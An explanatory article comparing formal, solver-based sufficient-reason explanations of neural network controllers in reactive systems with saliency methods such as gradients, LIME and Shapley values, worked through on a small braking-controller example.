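# Formal explanations of neural controllers in reactive systems, compared with saliency methods

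## Neural controllers and the question of why they acted

A neural controller is a neural network that decides what a machine or program does next. It reads a description of the current situation, such as the distances measured by a robot's sensors, and outputs an action, such as a left turn. The situation then changes, partly because of that action, and the network reads the new description and acts again. Engineers often produce these networks by deep reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training adjusts its weights according to a numerical reward for the results. Nobody writes down the rule by which the finished controller acts, so an engineer who wants to know why it braked has only the weights to examine.

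Some of these controllers already run on real hardware. *LeLaR* (2025) reports the first successful test in orbit of a neural network that controls a satellite's attitude, the direction it points. The researchers trained the network entirely in simulation, then ran it on a small satellite called InnoCube. According to the University of Würzburg's account of the project, an attitude controller stops a satellite from tumbling and turns it so that a camera or an antenna faces its target. In *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking*, Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez (2026) trained a controller to dock a refuelling spacecraft. So far it has run only in a simulator, where it captured its target in about 79% of attempts. The whole controller is one network of 75,273 parameters, with no separate monitor or planner for the approach path, so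 explaining why a particular approach failed means examining those parameters.

Roboticists call a controller of this kind a policy, meaning a function that maps each observed state to an action. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), some of the best-known weaknesses of learned policies are that they are hard to interpret, perform poorly in situations unlike their training data, and are vulnerable to inputs that an attacker has altered.

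### A system that runs in a loop

Computer scientists distinguish programs that finish from programs that keep responding. A compiler translates source code and stops, while an autopilot has to respond to each new reading for as long as readings arrive. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026), in *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, define reactive systems as those that interact with their environment indefinitely, and point out that the same model applies to hardware circuits and software. For a neural controller, the most important part of this interaction is feedback, because each action affects the next state the controller receives.

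In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) represent a reactive system as a tuple ⟨S, A, I, T⟩. S is the set of states, and each state is a list of feature values, one for each input of the network. A is the set of actions, and I specifies the initial states. T, the transition relation, is the set of triples (s, a, s′) such that state s′ may follow when the controller takes action a in state s. The controller is a neural network N that maps each state in S to an action in A. Everything here except the network is standard in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs.

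The word "may" is needed because the features record only part of the world, so the same state and action can lead to different next states. A lidar reading, for example, gives the distance to a wall but no information about what lies behind it. Reinforcement learning usually handles this with probabilities. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) gives a definition in which the state and action determine a probability distribution over next states. A transition relation drops the probabilities and records only which next states are possible, which is what a proof about every case needs. The relation is also a modelling choice, and it can be wrong. It can safely permit more than can happen in the world, since a proof that covers the extra cases also covers the real ones, but leaving out something that can happen is unsafe because the proof would not cover it.

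Bassan and colleagues' model of TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, gives an example of a realistic transition relation. The network has nine inputs: seven lidar readings, taken 30 degrees apart, plus the angle and distance to a target. It chooses between forward, left and right. When the robot turns 30 degrees to the right on the spot, the lidar readings shift by one position, the angle to the target changes by a fixed amount and the distance stays the same. The old state and the action therefore determine every input at the next step except the reading from the lidar beam that now points at a new part of the room.

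An execution is a finite record of such a run. A k-step execution consists of k states, s1 to sk, and the action the controller chose in each. The first state must be an initial state, and T must allow each later state to follow the previous state and action.

### A braking controller small enough to check by hand

In each layer of the network, every neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights and adds the results. Layers that did only this would reduce to a single weighted sum, so designers apply a nonlinear function between layers. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its output is a linear function of the input as long as no neuron's sum crosses zero. The last layer typically produces one number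 per action, and the controller takes the action with the largest number. In a toy network that Bassan and colleagues use, the input (1, 1, 1) gives the sums 7, 8 and 11, which the ReLUs leave unchanged. The outputs are then 15 and −4, so the network selects the first of the two options.

An even smaller network will do for working through the definitions. Take a vehicle whose controller has three inputs, each either 0 or 1. Input x1 is 1 if the lidar detects an obstacle, x2 is 1 if the camera detects one, and x3 is 1 if the battery is low. The network has a single ReLU and computes the score

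f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + 0.1·x3.

The controller brakes if f > 0.5 and otherwise goes. There are eight possible states, and four rows are enough to cover them:

| x1 (lidar) | x2 (camera) | 1 − x1 − x2 | ReLU of that | f if x3 = 0 | f if x3 = 1 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | GO |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | BRAKE |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | BRAKE |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | BRAKE |

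The controller brakes exactly when x1 or x2 is 1. The ReLU makes the two sensors redundant, because one detection raises the score to 1 and a second adds nothing. A low battery adds 0.1 in every row but never changes the action, because the score is at most 0.1 without an obstacle and at least 1 with one.

The vehicle also needs a transition relation. After BRAKE, x1 keeps its value because a stationary vehicle has the same object, or the same empty space, in front of its lidar. The other two inputs are free to change, since the camera may lose the object in bad light and the model doesn't restrict the battery input. This leaves four possible next states. After GO, the vehicle is somewhere else, so all three inputs are free and any of the eight states can come next. Any of the eight can also be the initial state.

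The execution to explain has two steps. In the first state, (1,1,1), both sensors detect an obstacle, the battery is low and the controller brakes. In the second, (1,0,1), the camera no longer detects the obstacle and the controller brakes again. The transition relation permits this because the lidar reading, x1, stays at 1 after the braking. It would not permit (0,1,1) as the second state, because x1 cannot drop to 0 while the vehicle stands still.

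### Putting questions to a solver

A table can list eight states, but it can't list all of TurtleBot's possible inputs, which are real numbers between 0 and 1. A question about all of them has to go to a solver, a program that searches for an answer using logic and arithmetic rather than trying inputs one at a time.

The question takes the form of a verification query ⟨P, N, Q⟩, where P is a condition on the input, N is the network and Q is a condition on the output. A solver determines whether any input meets P and produces an output that meets Q. SAT (satisfiable) means that such an input exists, and UNSAT amounts to a proof that none does. Q usually describes unwanted behaviour, so UNSAT is usually the desired answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the annual competition for such solvers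 follows the same convention, in which a specification defines what would count as a counterexample and a solver proves the property by showing that nothing meets the specification.

Two queries about the braking controller illustrate the answers SAT and UNSAT. First, let P be "the battery is low" and Q be "the action is GO". The answer is SAT, as the input (0,0,1) shows. The vehicle goes when no obstacle is in view, whether or not the battery is low. Now let P be "at least one sensor reports an obstacle", that is, x1 + x2 ≥ 1, with the same Q. Then 1 − x1 − x2 is at most 0, so the ReLU gives 0 and f is 1 + 0.1·x3, which is never below 1. No input that satisfies P leads to GO, so the answer is UNSAT. This argument does not check the states one by one, and it would also hold if the sensors reported fractions.

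Solvers for larger networks can reason in much the same way. Once the solver fixes whether each ReLU's sum is positive, the network is linear and the remaining problem is routine. But the number of combinations doubles with every ReLU. The TurtleBot networks have two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, and if all of them are ReLUs there are 2^64 combinations, about 18 billion billion. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the usual way around this. The solver computes safe upper and lower bounds on the output over a whole region of inputs, and splits the region only where the bounds are too loose to decide the question. That often works, but sometimes the solver runs out of time and the question stays open.

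A SAT answer is easier for an outsider to check than an UNSAT answer. A solver that answers SAT can output the input it found, and anyone can run the network on it. An UNSAT answer comes with no such input, so a user who has only the answer has to trust the solver. When two solvers disagree, the competition's organisers therefore run the network on the reported counterexample. They accept the SAT answer if the counterexample holds up and the UNSAT answer if it doesn't. Solvers earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

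### Why a controller is harder to explain than a classifier

Most research on explaining neural networks has dealt with classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs or loan applications into categories. The label a classifier gives one photograph does not affect which photograph it receives next, so an explanation can take the input as given and cover only how the network got from that input to the label.

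A controller's input depends on earlier steps, including the controller's own actions. In the second step of the braking example, the lidar reads 1, which is enough for the vehicle to brake. But the lidar has to read 1 only because it read 1 a step earlier and the vehicle braked. If the vehicle had gone instead, the transition relation would have allowed any reading. "It braked because the lidar reported an obstacle" is therefore true of the second step but omits the earlier reading and action that led to that report. Earlier steps also rule out some states. An explanation of the second step alone would have to allow for the state (0,1,1), which cannot occur there.

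Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux, in *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning*, attribute the added difficulty to having to reason about both the network's repeated runs and how each run changes the world in which the next one takes place. Marzari and colleagues make a related point about safety. A controller affects the states it later encounters, so small errors can build up, and a policy that withstands small disturbances at every step may still end in a collision after many steps.

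The standard tools do not handle this on their own. In Kaulen and colleagues' terms, the competition tests open-loop verification, which concerns a network's outputs for a given set of inputs. Closed-loop verification treats the network as the controller of a moving system, such as a car that has to keep a safe distance for some length of time. A query of the form ⟨P, N, Q⟩ contains no transition relation, so anyone asking about several steps has to write the transitions into it.

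Explanations also differ in what they explain. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning and sorted them by whether they explain a single action in a given state, a particular sequence of interactions with the environment, or the policy as a whole. Classifiers rarely call for explanations of sequences, but these are the natural choice for the braking vehicle, because we want to know why it braked and then braked again.

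### Scores, or a set that forces the action

Feature attribution methods, also called saliency methods, would explain why the vehicle braked in the state (1,1,1) by giving each feature a heuristic score for its importance to the decision. Two of the best known, LIME and SHAP, began as tools for explaining classifiers, as Saulières notes, and researchers later adapted them to controllers.

The other kind of answer is a set of features whose values force the action. The lidar reading alone is such a set, because when x1 is 1 the controller brakes whatever the camera and the battery indicator report. A solver can prove this with one query that returns UNSAT. The two kinds of answer can treat the battery indicator, x3, very differently. A method that scores features by their effect on f can reasonably give x3 some credit, since a low battery raises f by 0.1, but x3 is not needed in a set that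 forces braking.

Formal work on forcing sets dealt with single decisions until 2023, when two groups extended it to sequences of actions. Bassan and colleagues did so for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, and Selvey and colleagues for networks that choose the steps of a plan.

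## What saliency methods measure

A saliency method's scores depend on which of the network's outputs it explains, and a controller usually has several. Many controllers compute a number for each action, called a logit, and convert the logits into probabilities. Many also estimate the total reward the agent will collect from the current state onwards. These outputs can depend on different features. In a video game, for example, the points shown on the screen may help predict future reward but be irrelevant to whether to turn left.

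For the braking controller, the natural output to explain is the score f. Unless another output is specified, the calculations below explain f in the first state of the execution, (1,1,1).

### Gradients and perturbations

The simplest saliency method is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xi. Each derivative measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. The user chooses only the output. In the state (1,1,1), the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the ReLU outputs 0, and a slight change in either sensor reading leaves it at 0. The gradient is therefore (0, 0, 0.1). Only the battery gets a nonzero score, although it never changes the action. The gradient is correct, but it describes only an extremely small neighbourhood of the input, where the sensors make no difference.

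Perturbation methods make larger changes to the input. They replace part of it, giving a new input x′, and score that part by f(x) − f(x′). The user chooses the replacement values and how many features to replace at once. Setting each feature of the braking controller to 0 in turn gives scores of (0, 0, 0.1) again, because when one sensor is set to 0, the other still detects the obstacle. Setting both sensors to 0 together lowers f from 1.1 to 0.1, and the controller goes instead of braking. On an image, the size of the replaced patch determines which of these two results the user sees.

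LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs around the input. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, describe how this works on images. LIME divides the picture into segments, blacks out different combinations of them, records the output for each altered picture z, and fits a linear model. The scores are the coefficients b1 to bn that minimise

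Σ w(z) · (f(z) − b0 − b1z1 − … − bnzn)²,

where the weight w(z) is larger for pictures closer to the original. If we give all eight states of the braking controller equal weight, the scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0.1), and the sensors come out on top. Suppose instead that the weight falls tenfold with every feature that differs from (1,1,1). The scores are then about (0.09, 0.09, 0.1) and the battery comes first. So the ranking depends on how local the user wants the fit to be, and there is no obviously right answer to that.

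### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament with two parties of 49 seats and one of 2. Any two parties make a majority, so each of the three parties gets a third of the credit when a vote passes.

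In an explanation, the players are the features. Let v(C) be the network's output when only the features in the set C are known. The Shapley value of feature i, among n features, is

φi = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i. This is the average amount that feature i adds to the output if we reveal the features one at a time, over all possible orders. The scores always add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing. A feature that never changes the output gets 0, and two features that always contribute equally get equal scores. Together with a linearity condition, these requirements leave only one possible formula.

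v(C) is hard to define because a network can't run with some of its inputs missing. The simplest solution is to take the missing values from a fixed baseline. With an all-zero baseline, whichever sensor we reveal first raises f by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5 on average. The battery always adds 0.1, so the result is (0.5, 0.5, 0.1), which ranks the features sensibly. A baseline of (1,1,0), in which both sensors already detect an obstacle, gives (0, 0, 0.1), the same as the gradient.

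The alternative is to average over many possible values of the unknown features. SHAP, the Python package that introduces most engineers to Shapley values, samples these values as if the unknown features were independent of the known ones, which can produce combinations that never occur. Sampling only values consistent with the known features avoids this, but it can give a non-zero score to a feature the function ignores. In Beechey and colleagues' example, f(X1, X2) = X1, this happens to X2 whenever it is correlated with X1.

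| Method and settings, in state (1,1,1) | Lidar | Camera | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Perturbation, one feature at a time set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| LIME, weight falls tenfold per changed feature | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Shapley, baseline (0,0,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Shapley, baseline (1,1,0) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Shapley, unknown features equally likely to be 0 or 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
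| Shapley, baseline (0,0,0), scoring the action (BRAKE = 1, GO = 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Shapley values do better than gradients in this table, but they don't show whether the controller needs one sensor reading to brake or both. Suppose the vehicle brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, with the score g = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.1·x3 and the same threshold of 0.5. In the state (1,1,1), the Shapley values from the all-zero baseline are (0.5, 0.5, 0.1), the same as for the original controller, which needs only one reading. The gradient of g is (1, 1, 0.1), so it now ranks the sensors first. It differs between the two controllers, but it misses both sensors when either would be enough. A user who has only the scores can't tell which situation applies.

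### From images to agents

Much of the work applying these methods to agents uses video games. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred a small region of the current frame, compared the agent's logits before and after, and repeated this across the frame. A region's score is half the sum of the squared changes in the logits. They used logits rather than probabilities because the resulting pictures were sharper. A second map, made the same way from the estimate of future reward, often highlighted quite different parts of the screen.

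Greydanus and colleagues examined a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. From its play, the agent seemed to be luring the opponent to one side before hitting a winning shot. But as the ball approached, the saliency map showed little besides the agent's own paddle, and almost nothing on the ball. They took this as evidence that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that worked against this one predictable opponent.

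Their agents had a memory of earlier frames, but the method blurs only the current frame. Each score therefore describes one step with its history held fixed. They also tried shrinking the memory's contents by 1% to see when memory mattered most, but called the results preliminary.

In the braking vehicle's second state, (1,0,1), the Shapley values from an all-zero baseline are (1, 0, 0.1), so nearly all the credit goes to the lidar. To calculate these values, we have to run the controller on states in which the lidar reads 0, none of which can occur at this step. The scores also leave out the earlier reading and the braking that keep the lidar at 1.

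### Shapley values made for reinforcement learning

To work out what Shapley values should mean for an agent, Beechey and colleagues separate its behaviour (the probability of an action) from its outcome (the expected reward) and from a prediction of that outcome. In one example, a vehicle follows road signs that show the direction and distance to its destination. It turns right at the first junction, although the road to the left is just as short. The sign's direction and distance each get a Shapley value of 0.25 for behaviour, because either one is enough to raise the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1. Both get 0 for the outcome, because turning left would not have lowered the expected reward.

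Earlier work often blurred these distinctions. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), the same three researchers showed that Shapley values computed on an agent's value estimate explain neither how it acts nor how well it does. Their later paper illustrates this with Tic-Tac-Toe. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent draws every game, so the predicted reward is 0 in every position and every square gets a Shapley value of 0, even when the agent has to block an immediate loss. Computing Shapley values on the outcome instead gives the most credit to the opponent's two threatening marks.

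Beechey and colleagues fill in unknown features by averaging over the states that the agent visits, weighted by how often it visits them. This avoids impossible inputs, but it also changes what the scores measure. In the braking vehicle example, once the lidar reads 1, the vehicle brakes and the reading stays at 1, so the vehicle keeps braking. In a long enough run without a restart, it spends practically all its time braking. The probability of braking is then 1 whether we know all the features or none, and all three scores are 0. These scores correctly show how the present action differs from the vehicle's usual behaviour, but they don't explain why the vehicle won't move. The same thing can happen with real software. *ReShap* (2026) applies SHAP to several game-playing agents. One Pac-Man agent chose the same action throughout the recorded run, and its SHAP scores were negligible for every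 feature.

Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because the number of feature sets doubles with each feature and every set needs an average over states. TurtleBot's nine inputs give only 512 sets, so the averaging would be the harder part. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains one network to estimate v(C) and another to output the Shapley values directly. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error against the exact values fell below 0.01. The largest version had 36 features and at least 280 billion states, and it needed hardly more training than the version with 24 features. Nobody can compute the exact values at that size to check the estimates, and the second network's low training error shows only that its output is consistent with the first network's.

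### Tests with randomised networks

A saliency map can look convincing and have little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using image classifiers. In one test, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a lot in both tests.

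Randomising the network's layers changed the gradient maps, but it did not change the maps from Guided Backpropagation, however many layers were randomised. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without access to the network.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies it by the distance covered. On the braking controller, with an all-zero baseline, it also gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.1). After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the method's map, so someone judging by eye would have missed how much the signs of the scores had changed. Because of these sign changes, the scores' rank correlation with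 the original scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later reported that a version of SHAP for neural networks also responds to randomised weights.

These tests are a weak standard. The braking controller's gradient would pass them, because the 0.1 it assigns to the battery is a weight of the network, but would still leave out both sensors.

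### Tests on game-playing agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at what people conclude from saliency maps of agents. In 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that used such maps as evidence. Only 3 of these claims came with any further experiment. They then tested some typical claims themselves, using versions of Atari games in which they could change the game state directly instead of blurring pixels.

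In Breakout, a tunnel is a gap through which the ball can get behind the wall of bricks. The tunnel was bright on the saliency map, which seemed to support the popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole wall sideways, the tunnel became dimmer in some positions and brighter in others. Its brightness should have changed little if the map had reflected a general idea of a tunnel.

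In saliency maps of Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was about as bright as the player. The researchers froze the score, reset it, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers, and averaged 50 runs of each over 1,000 time steps. The agents did worse, often because they died early, so the displayed score affected what they did. But its brightness on the maps hardly changed. The correlation between changes in reward and changes in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 and was statistically significant for only one of the four alterations. The researchers also tested the impression that enemies become brighter as they approach. When they moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlation between distance and brightness never exceeded 0.063 in either direction.

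These results mainly cast doubt on how people interpret the maps. A map can correctly show how much blurring a patch changes the output without supporting the claim that the agent is aiming at a tunnel.

Huber and colleagues tested the scores more directly by comparing five perturbation methods on agents for four Atari games, with 1,000 states from each game. They started from a frame with every pixel hidden, uncovered 84 pixels at a time, highest scores first, and measured how quickly the agent's output for its original action recovered. They hid the pixels with either black or random noise. They measured two outputs, the estimated future reward and the advantage, which is roughly how much better the chosen action is than the alternatives.

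No method did well on all four combinations. In Pac-Man, maps made by blacking out patches were much better than random maps at finding pixels relevant to the estimated reward (3.08 to 0.53) when the test also hid pixels with black. When the test used noise, the same maps did worse than random ones (0.54 to 0.85). Covering patches with grey instead of black raised the score on the noise test to 2.98 but lowered the score on the black test to about the level of random maps. The researchers had searched 4,918 combinations of settings for the methods beforehand, so careless tuning is an unlikely explanation. The maps mostly captured how sensitive the agent is to one particular kind of damage to the picture.

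They also randomised the agent's output layer, which makes the final choice, and found that the maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method changed little. Measuring only the change in the chosen action's output, instead of summing the changes for all actions, largely fixed this problem.

### Evaluations from 2026

Recent tests have not settled whether saliency scores reflect a feature's causal effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores with the effects of strengthening or weakening 116 features inside a language model. The same design would also work for a controller. The scores correlated moderately with the size of the effect, at 0.256 for a linear probe and 0.279 for a neural one, but not significantly with its direction (−0.054 and −0.157). The linear probe's weights, which can be read without extra computation, did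 better on direction, at 0.410.

The results of tests used to evaluate saliency methods also depend on how the tests are set up. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that when a test removes or restores parts of an image, the result depends on the size of the parts, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the predicted class or the true one. Huber and colleagues had found much the same with agents. A tester can avoid some of these choices by comparing saliency methods with sets of features that provably force an action. Researchers have also compared LIME and SHAP with such sets.

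*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses a more practical test on agents trained for Crafter, a game in which the player explores an open world and gathers materials. A language model is given an explanation of an agent and predicts what the agent will do in a state the explanation did not cover. The more often the predictions are right, the more faithful the explanation is judged to be. Predicting behavior in new states is close to what most people want an explanation for, but the score must also depend on how well the language model interprets the explanation.

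### The case for using them anyway

Saliency methods work on networks of almost any size. Computing a gradient takes one backward pass through the network. Perturbation methods and LIME need only inputs and outputs, so they also work when the engineer has no access to the weights. Huber and colleagues allowed at most three seconds per saliency map when they chose their settings. Proofs about large networks are much harder to obtain, so a saliency map may be the only explanation available to an engineer.

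Saliency maps can also reveal real faults. Greydanus and colleagues added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained some agents to imitate the expert. Other agents got random pixels in the same place. The two kinds of agent played so similarly that the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching, but the maps showed clearly which ones were relying on the hints. The researchers then showed videos of one agent of each kind to 31 students. Without saliency maps, 48.4% thought the agent that used the hints had the more robust strategy, and 35.5% chose the other one. With the maps, the figures were 25.8% and 58.1%. The sample is small and the students always saw the plain videos first, so I would put more weight on the comparison of the maps, where the researchers knew in advance which agents had been given hints.

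In a less artificial case, saliency maps of a weak Pac-Man agent showed that it was not tracking the ghosts. This led the researchers to look at the rewards, where they noticed that the agent received no penalty for being caught by a ghost. The maps only had to suggest where to look, because anyone could check the rewards directly.

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) combines gradients with SHAP to check whether a controller for industrial compressed air responds to inputs such as pressure in a physically plausible way, and to debug single decisions. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for measuring how saliency patterns develop, since most earlier work on agents used saliency maps only for exploratory analysis.

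Atrey and colleagues accept exploratory use of saliency maps, but advise turning what a map suggests into a claim that an experiment could refute, and then running the experiment. Similarly, the Crafter benchmark lets SHAP suggest an explanation but allows only tools that run the agent itself in the verification step, for example by editing a state and recording the action that follows. Such a check is reliable for the states it tests. For the braking vehicle, four runs would be enough to confirm that a lidar reading of 1 leads to braking whatever the other two inputs are, but no number of runs could confirm an equivalent claim for TurtleBot.

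## Sufficient reasons for a single decision

A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values force the controller's action whatever the other features do. Let v be the input that the controller received, c = N(v) the action it chose, and F the set of all its input features. A subset E of F is a sufficient reason for c if

∀x: [ xi = vi for every i in E ] → N(x) = c.

Here x ranges over all possible inputs. The features in E keep their values from v, and the others can take any values in their ranges, including combinations that may never occur in practice.

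One verification query checks whether a set E meets this definition. P requires the features in E to equal their values in v, and Q requires an action other than c. If the query returns UNSAT, no input satisfies both conditions, so E is a sufficient reason. If it returns SAT, the solver's input is a counterexample. For the braking vehicle in state (1,1,1), the query for {x1} returns UNSAT, so the lidar reading alone is a sufficient reason. The query for {x3} is the earlier low-battery query, which returns SAT with the counterexample (0,0,1).

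Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, gave this kind of explanation for probabilistic classifiers. They converted each classifier into a decision diagram, a graph of tests that ends in "yes" or "no", and computed the explanations from the diagram. Such diagrams can grow exponentially with the number of features. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, avoided the diagram by translating the model into constraints and querying a solver, and they applied this method to neural networks. Shih and colleagues called their explanations "PI-explanations", after the prime implicants of logic, while Ignatiev and colleagues called theirs "abductive explanations". Many later papers reserve these names for sets with no superfluous features and call any other forcing set "weak".

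### Minimal and minimum reasons

The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, but not an informative one. Sufficiency is monotonic, meaning that adding a feature to a sufficient reason always gives another sufficient reason, since fixing more features leaves fewer inputs on which the decision could differ.

A reason is minimal if no smaller reason lies inside it, and minimum if no other reason has fewer features. Shih and colleagues' example is a classifier that decides university admissions from four facts about an applicant: work experience, whether this is a first application, the entrance exam and school grades. It admits a student who does well on all four. This decision has three minimal reasons:

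- work experience and grades
- work experience, first application and exam
- first application, exam and grades

Only the pair is minimum. The other two are longer, but neither can lose a feature and still force admission.

Because of monotonicity, checking that a reason E is minimal takes only one query for each of its features. If E contained a smaller reason, that reason would lack some feature i of E. E without i would contain the smaller reason, so it would also be a reason. It is therefore enough to check that E stops being a reason when each feature is removed on its own.

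Minimal reasons can be useful even for models that people can read. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) examines a decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions. For one position, the path through the tree has five conditions, but two of them are enough to guarantee the result.

### Finding a reason by deletion

The usual way to find a minimal reason is to start with all the features and try to delete them one at a time. Bassan and colleagues give the algorithm in five lines, which amount to this:

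```
1  E ← F
2  for each feature i in F:
3      if "E without i stays fixed, action ≠ c" is UNSAT:
4          E ← E without i
5  return E
```

Line 1 starts from a set that is certainly a reason. Line 2 goes through the features in the order the user chose. Line 3 frees feature i and every feature deleted so far, then runs one query. If the answer is UNSAT, the remaining features still force the action, so line 4 deletes i. If it is SAT, i stays in E. Line 5 returns E.

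In state (1,1,1), with the features in the order x1, x2, x3, the algorithm runs as follows:

| Feature tested | Features still fixed | Answer | E afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2, x3 | UNSAT | {x2, x3} |
| x2 | x3 | SAT, e.g. (0,0,1) | {x2, x3} |
| x3 | x2 | UNSAT | {x2} |

E is a reason at every stage, because line 4 deletes a feature only after a proof. The final set is also minimal. Each feature left in E is there because the solver found a counterexample to deleting it, and that counterexample still applies after later deletions because they leave fewer features fixed. No feature has to be tested twice, so the algorithm needs exactly one query per feature, or three for the vehicle and nine for TurtleBot. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) used five queries per explanation for a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with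 five inputs.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that it is unsound to test each feature separately and then free all those that pass. For the braking vehicle, freeing either the lidar or the camera alone can't change the action, but freeing both can.

The order in which the algorithm tests features affects the reason it returns. If it tests x2 before x1, it returns {x1} instead of {x2}, because whichever sensor it tests first is redundant at that point. The order can also affect the size of the reason. In the toy network that Bassan and colleagues use, the input (1,1,1) has two minimal reasons, the first two features together and the third alone. If the algorithm tests the third feature first, it deletes that feature and returns the other two, but if it tests the third feature last, it returns only that one. According to Boumazouza and colleagues, choosing a good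 order requires knowing which features are important, which the explanation is supposed to reveal. Saliency scores could supply an order, and bad scores might then lead to a longer reason but not a false one, since every deletion still needs a proof.

If the solver runs out of time on a feature, Huang and Marques-Silva keep that feature. The result is still a sufficient reason, though it may no longer be minimal.

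### Contrastive sets and the hitting-set duality

A contrastive set is a set of features whose change, with all the others held fixed, can change the decision. Formally, C is contrastive if

∃x: [ xi = vi for every i not in C ] and N(x) ≠ c.

The query is the same as before, with the features outside C fixed, but the answer must now be SAT. So C is contrastive exactly when the features outside C are not a sufficient reason. In state (1,1,1), {x1} is not contrastive, because the camera still detects the obstacle. The set {x1, x2} is contrastive, because the input (0,0,1) changes the decision, and it is the only minimal contrastive set.

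A contrastive set makes a different decision possible but does not guarantee one. If the lidar reading changes to 0 but the camera reading stays at 1, the vehicle still brakes. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a stronger type of explanation that does guarantee a change. Such an explanation gives some features specific new values, may hold others at their old values, and lets the rest vary. Setting both sensor readings to 0 guarantees that the vehicle goes, whatever the battery indicator reads.

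Reasons and contrastive sets determine each other. A hitting set of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them, and it is minimal if no smaller hitting set lies inside it. The duality has two halves:

1. The minimal reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive sets.
2. The minimal contrastive sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal reasons.

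To prove the first half, suppose that E shares no feature with some contrastive set C. Then some input x differs from v only on features in C and leads to another action. Since x agrees with v on E, E is not a reason. Conversely, suppose that E is not a reason. Then some input x agrees with v on E but leads to another action, and the features on which x differs from v form a contrastive set that shares no feature with E. The reasons are therefore exactly the sets that hit every contrastive set. Every contrastive set contains a minimal one, so it is enough to hit the minimal ones.

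For the second half, recall that C is contrastive exactly when the features outside it are not a reason. By monotonicity, those features are a reason exactly when they contain one, which means that some reason shares no feature with C. So C is contrastive exactly when it shares a feature with every reason, and again it is enough to check the minimal reasons.

In state (1,1,1), the minimal reasons are {x1} and {x2}. The smallest set that hits both is {x1, x2}, the contrastive set found above. Conversely, a set hits {x1, x2} if it contains either sensor, so the minimal hitting sets are {x1} and {x2}.

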